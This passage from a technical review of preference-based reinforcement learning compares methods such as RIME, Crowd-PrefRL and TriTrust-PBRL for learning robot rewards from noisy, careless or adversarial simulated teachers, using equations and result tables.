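Dense rewards make the teacher's work easier too. If a task gave a reward only on success, both clips in most pairs would have a total reward of 0, and the Oracle, as the paper defines it, would always name the second one as better. Working from joint readings instead of camera images is another large simplification. When Metcalf and colleagues gave PEBBLE images on Walker, with 1,000 labels from the Oracle, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.85 from joint readings. The change of input lowered the score far more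 than any of the irrational teachers did.

A low normalized return is also hard to interpret, because 0 means no reward, not the performance of an untrained agent. On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored between 0.36 and 0.49 with only 50 labels, whichever teacher gave them. Its score of 0.55 with 2,000 labels from the Mistake teacher may therefore reflect very little learning from the teacher. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a related problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a trivial reward function produces good policies on many standard tasks. A good score on such a task is therefore not evidence that the algorithm learned what the teacher wanted.

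### A forerunner: DERAIL

Some failures in preference-based reinforcement learning are not caused by the teacher's errors. A year before B-Pref, *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of very small tasks, each designed to test one ability. It used perfect teachers, with labels from the true reward and demonstrations from an optimal policy.

In one task, Branching, the agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and one wrong choice leads to a dead end. Random choices succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts. Over 15 runs, Christiano and colleagues' method did worse here than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, probably because the agent had to find the right path before the teacher could prefer it.

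Freire and colleagues describe how such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it reaches an excellent state for the first time. The reward model's prediction for that state is arbitrary, and probably lower than the one for a fairly good state that the teacher has already approved. The agent therefore learns to avoid the new state, the teacher gets no more clips of it, and nothing corrects the prediction. Of three remedies, making the agent act at random 10% of the time while collecting clips gave the most stable results. PEBBLE's pre-training addresses part of this problem by giving the teacher more varied clips at the start.

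The suite also shows that a benchmark score can easily reflect programming details. Three implementations of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, performed differently when they should have behaved alike. On a task where the best action was to end the run early, two did worse than random choice, while the third succeeded. The results were reversed when the best action was to keep going.

In another task, preference labels have an advantage over demonstrations. The demonstrator and the agent start in different places, so the demonstrations never show the choice the agent faces. A teacher can compare the two outcomes directly and say which is better.

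### Later teachers and tasks

Some later work uses B-Pref's teachers unchanged, including *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from wrong labels. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) released three environments that B-Pref lacks, in which an arm reaches for a target, a robot runs and a spacecraft lands. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour.

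*LEMUR* (2026) simulates teachers who disagree without either being wrong. Two teachers of a running robot weigh two goals differently, from a mild conflict (60/40 against 40/60) to a strong one (90/10 against 10/90). The method trains a separate reward model for each teacher. Pooling their labels would have hidden the conflict, as with the taxi passengers who disagreed about speed and comfort. At every level of conflict, the method's agent earned over 90% of the return of an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

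Teachers can also differ in what they know. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) simulates four teachers whose β varies with the situation, so each is reliable on some clips and careless on others. PEBBLE learned much better when the most reliable teacher for each pair gave the label than when a teacher was chosen at random (five runs). However, the agent was given the β values, which it would have to estimate if the teachers were human.

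*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also includes hostile teachers. Its simulated crowds mix reliable experts (β = 1), experts who answer at random (β = 0) and adversarial experts (β = −1), who choose the worse option more often than the better one. For example, an adversarial expert might choose the better option only 45% of the time. In B-Pref's code, however, β = −1 means a perfectly rational teacher (the Oracle), so copying that setting from this paper into B-Pref would not simulate an adversary.

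## How can an agent tell which preference labels and teachers to trust?

An agent that ignored wrong labels could avoid much of the damage they caused in B-Pref, but it isn't told which labels are wrong. It can only look for labels that contradict the rest of the data or teachers who contradict the others.

### Checking each label against the reward model

*RIME* adds a filter to PEBBLE that compares every label with the reward model's own prediction. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a label that names a winner, this is the same as the label's cross-entropy loss:

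$$D = -\ln \hat P(\text{label})$$

If the reward model gives the teacher's choice a 90% chance, $D$ is 0.11. At 10% it is 2.30, and at 0.1% it is 6.91. After each session of questions, RIME goes through all the labels collected so far:

1. If $D$ is below a lower threshold, RIME keeps the label.
2. If $D$ is above 6.91, RIME reverses the label.
3. If $D$ is between the two thresholds, RIME leaves the label out.
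4. The reward model then trains on the kept and reversed labels.

RIME starts each check from the teacher's original labels, so it can leave out a label in one session and include it in a later one.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on a correct label never exceeds ρ. The reward model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the opposite answer. A flipped label must therefore have a divergence of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, or roughly $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. RIME takes ρ to be the largest loss among the labels it used last time and adds some tolerance:

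$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + c_t\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $c_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The tolerance is there because the agent's behaviour keeps changing, so a correct label may differ from the reward model's prediction when the clips show new behaviour.

Suppose a teacher compares a steady walk with a stumble and picks the stumble by accident. Let ρ be 0.3 and $s$ be 0.5 throughout. The lower threshold starts at 2.85 and falls to 1.85. As the reward model improves, RIME treats the same label in three different ways:

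| Stage of training | Predicted lead of the steady walk | Probability of the teacher's label | Divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.5 | 0.076 | 2.58 | Kept |
| Later | 4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | Left out |
| Late | 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | Reversed |

The threshold is guaranteed to separate correct labels from flipped ones only if ρ is below 0.69, which means that the reward model already favours the right segment in every correctly labelled pair. If ρ is 1, a correct label can have a loss of 1 while a flipped label has a loss of only 0.46. The filter therefore needs a fairly good reward model to begin with, although its purpose is to help train one.

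In PEBBLE, the switch from a novelty reward to an untrained reward model erases much of what the agent learned while exploring, and wrong labels make the setback worse. RIME's *warm start* is meant to reduce this loss. It trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during exploration, so the agent's networks are consistent with one another when the next phase begins. This reward model also gives more information than a random one for checking the first labels, although it has learned which states are unusual rather than which behaviour the teacher wants.

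### How much the filter helps

The table compares RIME with PEBBLE as the share of flipped labels rises and the number of labels stays the same. Scores are averages over five runs. The Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk scores are returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the scores for the two robot-arm tasks are success rates in percent.

| Task and labels | RIME, 10% | PEBBLE, 10% | RIME, 20% | PEBBLE, 20% | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% |
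|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 500 | 909 | 749 | 806 | 490 | 493 | 230 |
| Quadruped-walk, 2,000 | 484 | 292 | 400 | 171 | 117 | 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 21.6 | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5 | 36.6 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 15.7 |

RIME's biggest advantage over PEBBLE is on Button Press with 20% noise, where it succeeds more than four times as often. At 30% noise, it does slightly worse than PEBBLE on Quadruped and much worse on Hammer, a task in which a robot arm drives a screw into a wall. The Hammer results vary so much between runs (RIME's standard deviation is 44 points at 10% noise) that five runs are too few to draw firm conclusions.

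When both methods had twice as many labels, RIME regained its lead over PEBBLE at 30% noise. Its return rose to 741 on Walker and 301 on Quadruped, compared with 431 and 165 for PEBBLE, and its success rate on Button Press rose to 80.0%, compared with 22.0%. In a broader comparison, with five error rates from 10% to 30% and ten runs at each, RIME had the higher average on five of six tasks. On Cheetah-run, the sixth, the two were about equal (602 for RIME and 605 for PEBBLE).

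At higher error rates, even many more labels did not help much. With 45% of the labels flipped on Walker, RIME's return was 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. This is largely because, by the flip-rate algebra, 10,000 labels at 45% noise carry only about as much information as 100 clean ones, and a filter can't recover the missing information.

On Walker with 30% noise, RIME's warm start and filter worked much better together than separately. The warm start alone gave a return of 483 and the filter alone 457, both close to PEBBLE's 431, while the two together gave 741. On Button Press, most of the gain came from the filter, which raised success from 22.0% to 64.7% without the warm start. Some of RIME's advantage is unrelated to wrong labels, because it also had a higher return than PEBBLE on Walker when the teacher made no errors (959 against 877, five runs).

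Adaptive denoising training, a simpler filter that drops the labels with the largest losses, up to a fixed share of the data, also did fairly well. With 30% noise it reached 295 on Quadruped and 74.1% on Button Press, close to RIME's 301 and 80.0%, but it did clearly worse on Walker (572 against 741). The researchers set the share to 30%, the true error rate, which someone working with human teachers would not know.

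### Other ways to limit a wrong label

RIME uses the reward model to check the labels that trained it. This stops working once the network has memorized a wrong label, because the label then has a low loss and looks correct. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by training three reward models that select clean labels for one another, with the help of a few demonstrations. Each network starts from different random weights, so if one has memorized the accidental vote for the stumble, another may not have. Huang and colleagues tested the method with up to 40% of the labels wrong. The three models can still share a mistake because they learn from the same teacher.

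A filter has to decide whether each label is right. Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat errors as *sparse outliers* instead. Most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a few depart from it by any amount. A standard way to express this is to give every label an adjustment δ, which is usually zero, and to charge a price λ for using it. If $g$ is the predicted lead of the segment that the teacher chose, the loss for one label is

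$$\min_{\delta\ge 0}\;\Big[-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+\delta)}}+\lambda\,\delta\Big]$$

When the reward model gives the label a probability above $1-\lambda$, the best δ is zero. Below that, δ grows just enough to raise the probability to $1-\lambda$. This limits how hard any label can pull on the reward model. With λ = 0.3, the pull of a wrong label on an obvious pair falls from 0.993 to 0.3, a far larger drop than label smoothing achieves. The drawback is that the pull of a correct label that contradicts the reward model is also limited to 0.3.

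All these methods assume that a reward model learns the true pattern before it memorizes the errors. There is good reason to expect this when errors are random. Suppose ten labels compare steady walks with stumbles, and two are wrong. The eight correct labels outweigh the two wrong ones during training, so the network first learns that steady walking is better. Fitting the two exceptions takes longer because the network must learn what is peculiar to those clips. This order is less likely when labels are few or the error rate is close to one half. The assumption fails when the wrong labels agree with one another, because the errors then form a pattern too.

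A filter can also reject correct labels. If the reward model undervalues an excellent new state, as Freire and colleagues described, a label favouring that state will have a high divergence. RIME may then discard the label or reverse it, which would teach the agent to avoid the state. The tolerance in the lower threshold reduces this risk, but the threshold for reversing a label has no tolerance.

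### Estimating reliability from agreement

If the system records who gave each label, it can judge teachers by all the labels they gave. When several teachers label the same pair, a majority vote gives a careless teacher as much influence as a careful one. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) instead weights each vote by the teacher's reliability, estimated without knowing any correct answers.

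This is possible because reliable teachers agree with one another more often. Suppose that teacher $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, that teachers make their errors independently, and that each of the two segments is the better one half the time. Write an answer as +1 or −1. The average product of two teachers' answers is then

$$\mathbb E[f_i f_j] = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Take three teachers, Dana, Eli and Fay. Dana and Eli agree on 66% of pairs, Dana and Fay on 58%, and Eli and Fay on 54%. The average products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two that involve Dana and dividing by the third gives

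$$(2a_{\text{Dana}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.32\times0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

so Dana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Eli and 60% for Fay. A simple majority vote among them would be right 83% of the time. If each vote has a weight of $2a_i-1$, Dana's 0.8 outweighs the other two combined, and the result is right 90% of the time.

Weighting helps here because the teachers differ so much in accuracy. If all three were right 73% of the time, which is their average here, they would have equal weights and the result would be a majority vote. With more than three teachers, Chhan and colleagues use the *spectral meta-learner*, which takes the weights from the leading eigenvector of the answers' covariance matrix. These are roughly the weights that best explain which teachers agree with each other.

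Chhan and colleagues tested weighted voting on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 teachers, with 100 random crowds of each size. They created the teachers by combining B-Pref's settings at random, with β between 0.1 and 10, a slip rate of up to 20% and a slight tendency to forget the start of a clip. Most teachers were therefore wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. They then trained PrefPPO agents on three simulated robots, with ten runs per method, and dropped the best two and worst two runs before averaging. In most cases, weighted votes produced better agents than majority votes or any one teacher's labels, especially when the teachers' error rates varied widely. They call these results preliminary.

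The method requires many labels because every teacher has to judge every pair. If 11 teachers judge 1,000 pairs, they give 11,000 labels, but the reward model learns from only 1,000 comparisons. The method also depends on teachers making independent errors. If Eli and Fay are both impressed by fast movement, this shared bias will make them agree more often, and the method will overestimate their accuracy.

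An agent also can't tell from agreement alone which side is right. Dana, Eli and Fay would agree exactly as often if they were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time as if they were right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, because reversing every label doesn't change which labels match. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that most of the crowd shares the intended goal.

### Giving a teacher negative weight

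*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* estimates reliability even when no two teachers judge the same pair. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives every teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learns it together with the reward model. The predicted probability that teacher $k$ prefers segment 1 is

$$\hat P_k(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_k[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}$$

A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the teacher tends to agree with the reward model. When $\alpha_k$ is zero, the formula gives each segment a probability of one half, whatever the segments are, so the teacher's labels have no effect on the reward. A negative $\alpha_k$ reverses the labels, so a teacher who always picks the worse segment, perhaps because they misread the instructions, is as useful as one who always picks the better segment.

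Training adjusts the trust values by gradient descent. Suppose a teacher's trust value is 0 and the reward model scores segment 1 higher than segment 2 by 2. If the teacher picks segment 1, the update raises the trust value, and if they pick segment 2, it lowers the value by the same amount. For a teacher who answers at random, increases and decreases are equally frequent. Pairs with a large predicted gap have more effect than close ones, which makes sense because even a careful teacher may get a close pair wrong.

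However, reversing the reward and every trust value at once leaves all the predictions unchanged. An agent trained on the reversed reward would try to do the task as badly as possible. To avoid this, the method starts with every segment scored 0 and all teachers trusted equally. The first updates then amount to a vote, and the side with more consistent teachers determines the sign of the learned reward.

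The researchers tested this idea without a robot, using artificial segments with known rewards. In the table, a "hostile" teacher is one with β = −1. The percentages are the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed the right way:

| Teachers | Reward model starts at zero | Reward model starts with large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
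| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

The runs covered every possible mixture of ten teachers. Starting at zero gave the right direction in about 99% of runs where reliable teachers outnumbered hostile ones. The learned reward pointed in the wrong direction when hostile teachers outnumbered reliable ones.

The tests on simulated robots used four teachers, one of them hostile, and ten runs per method. On Sweep Into, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME roughly half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. On Cheetah-run, TriTrust-PBRL had returns of about 800, and the other preference-based methods reached at most 570. RIME was at a disadvantage because it does not take into account that the contradictory labels all come from one teacher. The differences between the methods were smaller when the hostile teacher was replaced by one who answered at random.

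In another test on Walker-walk, a hostile teacher was sometimes more useful than a random one. With 500 labels from two reliable and three random teachers, the return averaged 263 over five runs. Replacing one random teacher with a hostile one raised the average to 533, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 labels. A teacher who is hostile only some of the time is less useful, because the wrong answers partly cancel the right ones and the trust value settles near zero.

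The method's main weakness is that it gives each teacher only one trust value. If someone is a reliable judge of driving but not of parking, that value averages their reliability on the two tasks.

### Fitting several reward models

RIME and TriTrust-PBRL both assume there is one correct reward function and treat disagreement with it as error. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that labels from a large crowd often conflict because people judge by different criteria. One person may look for smooth movement and another for speed, and a single reward model has to compromise between them.

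PrefMoE trains four reward models, called experts, which share part of one network. Another small network, the router, looks at a whole segment and gives each expert a weight. If $g_k(\sigma)$ is the weight of expert $k$ and $\hat R_k(\sigma)$ is its score for the segment, the final score is

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat R_k(\sigma)$$

The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty when the router uses some experts much more than others. Without the penalty, the router soon relied on a single expert.

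Yuan and colleagues used labels from real people, 100 of them for the walking and maze tasks and 10 for the robot-arm tasks. They trained each agent by offline reinforcement learning on recorded behaviour, with rewards from the learned model. One of the comparison methods, PrefMMT, is the same network with a single expert. Another is a version of RIME's filter adapted to a fixed set of labels. It uses a simpler reward model that scores each step separately, so the fairest comparison for the filter is the same kind of model without it. The scores are averages over five runs, on D4RL's scale for the walking and maze tasks (0 for a random policy, 100 for an expert) and as success rates for the arm:

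| Tasks | Step-by-step model | The same with RIME's filter | PrefMMT (one expert) | PrefMoE (four experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running tasks | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five robot-arm tasks | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Most of PrefMoE's lead over the filter comes from processing whole sequences, which PrefMMT also does. The extra experts added 6.9 points on the walking and running tasks, 6.4 in the mazes and 1.2 on the arm.

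Yuan and colleagues also argue that the filter discards real disagreement. It lowered the score on three of the five robot-arm tasks, and they suggest that it was rejecting pairs that people found hard to judge. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores. They make a similar claim about recordings of near-expert behaviour, which their results do not support. The filter raised the score on all three tasks that used such recordings, slightly on two and by ten points on the third.

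Flipping a further 30% of the labels at random lowered the average score on the walking and running tasks by 7.5 points with the filter, about 10 with PrefMoE and 20 with PrefMMT. PrefMMT then scored below the filtered model, while PrefMoE still had the highest score.

It is less clear that the four experts represent four kinds of people. The router receives the segment but not the identity of the person who judged it, so PrefMoE gives each segment only one score. It would have to average the labels of the taxi passengers who disagreed about speed and comfort, just as a single model does. The experts can apply different criteria to different segments, which may simply make the reward model more flexible. One result does suggest that the experts capture differences between people. PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well with labels from only 10 teachers, but the gap between them grew as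 the number of teachers rose to 100 while the number of labels stayed the same.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far the agent has taken whatever labels it was given, but it may also be able to choose which teacher answers each question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable teacher is often the wrong choice because, as in Chan and colleagues' two-option example, the agent can use errors to infer how large a gap in reward is.

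A small case shows when each teacher is worth asking. Suppose that a careful teacher has β = 5 and a careless one has β = 1, and that the agent can ask one of them to compare options A and B. In the first situation it knows that the rewards differ by 1 but not which option is better. In the second it knows that A is better but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. Both possibilities are equally likely in each case. The table shows how much one answer reduces the expected squared error of the agent's estimate:

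| What the agent needs to learn | Careless teacher (β = 1) | Careful teacher (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better | 21% | 97% |
| Whether the gap is 1 or 3 | 9% | 0.3% |

The careful teacher picks A at least 99.3% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so the answer barely helps in the second situation. The careless teacher picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. If the careless teacher picks B, the probability that the gap is 1 rises from 50% to 85%.

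Barnett and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing teachers. Before each question, the agent calculates the expected error of its estimate after an answer from each teacher, and asks the teacher whose answer would make that expected error smallest. They tested the rule in a simulation where an agent learns how much diners care about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. The agent could choose from 21 teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. It asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants in each of 100 runs. The rule produced more accurate estimates than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing one at random or always asking the teacher with β = 1. The agent first chose more rational teachers, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad. It moved towards less rational ones as the remaining uncertainty shifted to how much each feature mattered.

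To use the rule, the agent must know each teacher's β. If the agent in the second situation mistook the careless teacher for the careful one, a single choice of B would make it more than 99.99% certain that the gap was 1, even though a careless teacher makes that choice one time in 21 when the gap is 3. The rule also requires that the teachers share one reward function, which is doubtful for restaurants, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Barnett and colleagues leave neural-network reward models to later work.

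Teachers may also be reliable about different things. Suppose one teacher has β = 5 for clips of driving and β = 0.5 for clips of parking, and another has the reverse. For a pair of clips with a reward gap of 1, the teacher with the higher β is right 99% of the time and the other 62%. Choosing between them at random gives 81%, and a single trust value for each teacher can't improve on this, because both have the same average. Daniels-Koch and Freedman avoid this problem in *The Expertise Problem* by sending each question to the right specialist, but the agent must then know which teacher is more reliable on each kind of question.

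Estimating such expertise from the labels is harder. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the reward and each teacher's expertise together and lets the expertise vary with the situation. The method works on recorded data for one-step decisions, assumes that no teacher is hostile, and uses a set of trusted labels to choose the final model. Like the expert checks in LEOS-IL, these labels provide the evidence from outside the crowd that is needed to tell which teachers are right.

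### Error or a difference in values?

A method that corrects errors can do damage when teachers sincerely disagree. Suppose TriTrust-PBRL learns from the 100 taxi passengers, and every pair consists of a quick, rough ride and a slow, gentle one. The 40 passengers who prefer gentle rides always contradict the majority, so their trust values become negative. The method then reverses their labels and counts their votes for comfort as votes for speed.

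How reliable these passengers look depends on which pairs of rides they compare. Everyone prefers a ride that is both quicker and gentler. If half the pairs included such a ride, each of the 40 would agree with the majority half the time and would look like someone answering at random. With more of these pairs, they would look reliable. A low trust value may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than the quality of the teacher. Comparing teachers' answers on pairs with and without a trade-off would help to separate these two causes, since a careless teacher makes mistakes on both kinds of pair.

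Asking passengers the same question twice is another test, which can separate near-indifference from firm disagreement. Suppose that 60 of 100 passengers choose the quick ride over the comfortable one. If all of them are nearly indifferent and each picks the quick ride with a probability of 60%, they will repeat their own answer only 52% of the time. If 60 firmly prefer speed and 40 firmly prefer comfort, nearly all of them will repeat it. A single round of labels looks the same in both cases. B-Pref's agents rarely repeat a pair, so they collect almost no evidence of this kind.

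Crowd-PrefRL can look for a minority with its own goal by checking who agrees with whom, because people in such a group agree with one another but disagree with everyone else. Chhan and colleagues report early evidence that this works. The designer could then train a separate reward model for each group, as *LEMUR* does for each teacher, but the method does not determine how to weigh one group's wishes against another's.

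Whether a label counts as an error can depend on whose reward function is the standard. In a test of RIME with people, five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE. The students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts almost 40% of the time. The researchers counted every disagreement as an error, though some of the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

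Labels can be consistent and still misrepresent what a teacher wants. If a robot arm wobbles when it moves fast, a teacher who never notices the wobble will give the same wrong answer every time, and so will others who miss it. Showing the clip again in slow motion would help distinguish teachers who missed the wobble from those who don't mind it. If a teacher then changes their answer, the first label was a mistake. If they see the wobble and still prefer the fast clip, reversing their label would train the reward model on the wrong preference.

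## What happens when teachers' errors follow a pattern?

Most of RIME's results came from labels that a program had flipped at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das) tested RIME's filter on simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips they compare.

They describe each teacher by a *noise function* $N(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)$, the probability that the teacher flips the correct label for that pair. A constant $N$ gives random noise. If $N$ varies with features of the clips, the result is *feature-dependent noise*, a form of systematic error. There are four main types:

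- **Similar clips.** The closer two clips are, the more often the teacher gets them wrong. One version sets $N=\min(1,\,1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the recorded clips, so the teacher errs a quarter of the time at a distance of 2 and always at a distance of 1 or less. A person might make this error with two nearly identical walks, one of which has a slight limp. Another version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed the clips.
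- **Large feature magnitudes.** The teacher errs on pairs that differ greatly in some feature, such as the torque at a robot's joints. A person watching a robot shake violently may not notice that it is also making better progress.
- **Uncertain pairs.** The teacher gives the wrong label whenever the reward model predicts nearly equal returns for the two clips. Someone who has only ever seen the robot walk may misjudge its first attempts to hop, which are new to the reward model too.
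- **Hybrids.** Each pair gets a score of $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)u$, where $f$ measures similarity or magnitude and $u$ measures the reward model's uncertainty. The teacher errs on the pairs with the highest scores, as a novice might when comparing two nearly identical first hops.

The magnitude-type teacher cannot be reproduced from the published formula alone. With the formula's standard setting, a torque difference of 3 gives a flip probability of 0.8 if the high-torque clip comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, although the paper assumes the order makes no difference.

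### How RIME's filter coped

Li and colleagues trained RIME on three simulated robots, with 1,000 labels for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped. They made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong and ran each combination five times. The table gives average returns at two of these rates:

| Errors | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
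|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similar clips, after compression | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
| Large torque differences | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Uncertain pairs | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar and uncertain | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Torque and uncertain | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |

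The most striking result was on HalfCheetah with 40% of the labels wrong. RIME's return fell from 309 when the errors were random to 2 when the errors were on uncertain pairs, and to 0.04 when they were on pairs that were both similar and uncertain.

On Walker, however, several patterns did less harm than random errors. With 30% of the labels wrong, RIME's return was 625 when the errors fell on large torque differences and 363 when they were random. Li and colleagues also built an adversarial teacher that uses the true rewards to attack the filter. On Walker, it did less harm than random errors at every error rate.

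With 10% of the labels wrong, patterned errors led to a lower average return than random ones in 83% of cases (20 of 24, from eight patterns on three tasks). The share was 46% with 20% of the labels wrong, 75% with 30% and 67% with 40%. The 10% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the 20 gaps is twice as large as its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations. All eight patterns on a task are also compared with the same five runs of random noise, so if those runs happened to go well, every pattern would look harmful. For the hybrid of torque and uncertainty, the researchers tried several values of α and chose one for each task and error rate, which may have made this hybrid look harder than it would with a fixed α.

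The evidence from HalfCheetah at 40% is much stronger. Five of the eight patterns lowered the return there by more than three standard errors.

Tests on a robot arm gave similar contrasts. On the Button Press task with 40% of the labels wrong, the average return was 1,238 with random errors, 68 with errors on uncertain pairs, and 2,907 with errors on pairs that differed greatly in how far the robot's hand moved. Li and colleagues suggest that this last kind of error is easy to filter because the wrong labels share an obvious feature. Alternatively, clips that differ greatly in movement may also differ greatly in reward. The reward model would then rank them with high confidence, making a wrong label easy to detect.

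### Why errors on uncertain pairs get through

*RIME* filters labels by how strongly they diverge from the reward model's prediction, which only works if the model makes a clear prediction. With the lower threshold set at 1.85, for example, the filter leaves out a wrong label if the reward model correctly scores the better clip 4 points higher. If the predicted lead is only 0.2, the right label has a divergence of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80, so the filter keeps whichever label the teacher gives.

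The filter therefore misses nearly every wrong label from a teacher who errs only on uncertain pairs. Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because the teacher reverses every label on these pairs.

Preferring the wrong clip does little harm when the two clips' true rewards are nearly the same. This probably explains why errors on similar clips lowered HalfCheetah's return only from 309 to 270 at 40% noise. Errors can do more harm when the reward model predicts similar rewards only because it has not yet learned to tell the clips apart. It might rate a robot's first good stride no higher than a shuffle, for example, and a correct label would then be especially useful. Choosing questions by entropy, one of the methods that worked best in B-Pref, would increase the harm by sending the teacher more pairs with similar predicted rewards.

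These simulated teachers also mislead the learner more than a confused person would. Someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time, so over many such pairs the guesses mostly cancel out. B-Pref's Equal teacher avoids this noise by declaring a tie, an option that Li and colleagues leave out. The uncertain-pairs teacher is wrong every time, which would require a person to see a difference and consistently prefer the worse clip.

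### Do methods without a filter do better?

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that make no attempt to find wrong labels. One was PEBBLE, on which RIME is built. Another was RUNE, which uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide the agent's exploration. The third, *SURF* (2022), lets the reward model label extra pairs itself when its confidence is above a threshold, and creates further training data by modifying existing clips. The table gives average returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of the labels wrong, over five runs:

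| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similar clips | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Large torque differences | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Uncertain pairs | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similar and uncertain | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Torque and uncertain | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

RIME had the highest return with random errors and the lowest with errors on uncertain pairs. The other methods still learned something from teachers who made errors on uncertain pairs, so the labels had some value, and RIME's filter may have made them worse. Once a reward model has learned some reversed labels, its predictions will contradict later correct labels, which RIME may then discard or reverse.

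But this happened only on HalfCheetah. When the errors fell on uncertain pairs, PEBBLE beat RIME there at all four error rates, while RIME beat PEBBLE at all four on Quadruped. RIME's warm start may have helped on Quadruped, but the tests don't separate its effect from the filter's.

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter often do better. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The percentages are lower when calculated from the average returns in their tables. Across eight kinds of error, including random error, and four error rates, RIME failed to get the highest average in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME was slightly worse than average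 on HalfCheetah and clearly better on the other two tasks.

SURF was usually the worst method on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that its extra labels amplify the teacher's errors, because a reward model that has learned a mistake will repeat it when it labels new pairs. This is plausible, but SURF was also well behind PEBBLE (396 against 635) with only 10% random errors, so some of its disadvantage may have another cause.

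A designer who knows the pattern of errors can do better than a general filter. In a test on Walker, the teacher made errors on similar clips, and the researchers trained the reward model on only the least similar pairs. Using the true error rate to decide how many pairs to drop consistently beat plain RIME. Keeping the least similar half, without using the error rate, still helped at 30% and 40% noise. Dropping similar pairs loses little because their labels carry little information, whereas dropping uncertain pairs would remove the ones most useful for training the reward model.

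### AI models as teachers

Researchers can use AI models to study errors that nobody designed. They increasingly use these models to label clips because the models are cheaper than people, and in tasks with a known reward function, researchers can identify which labels are wrong.

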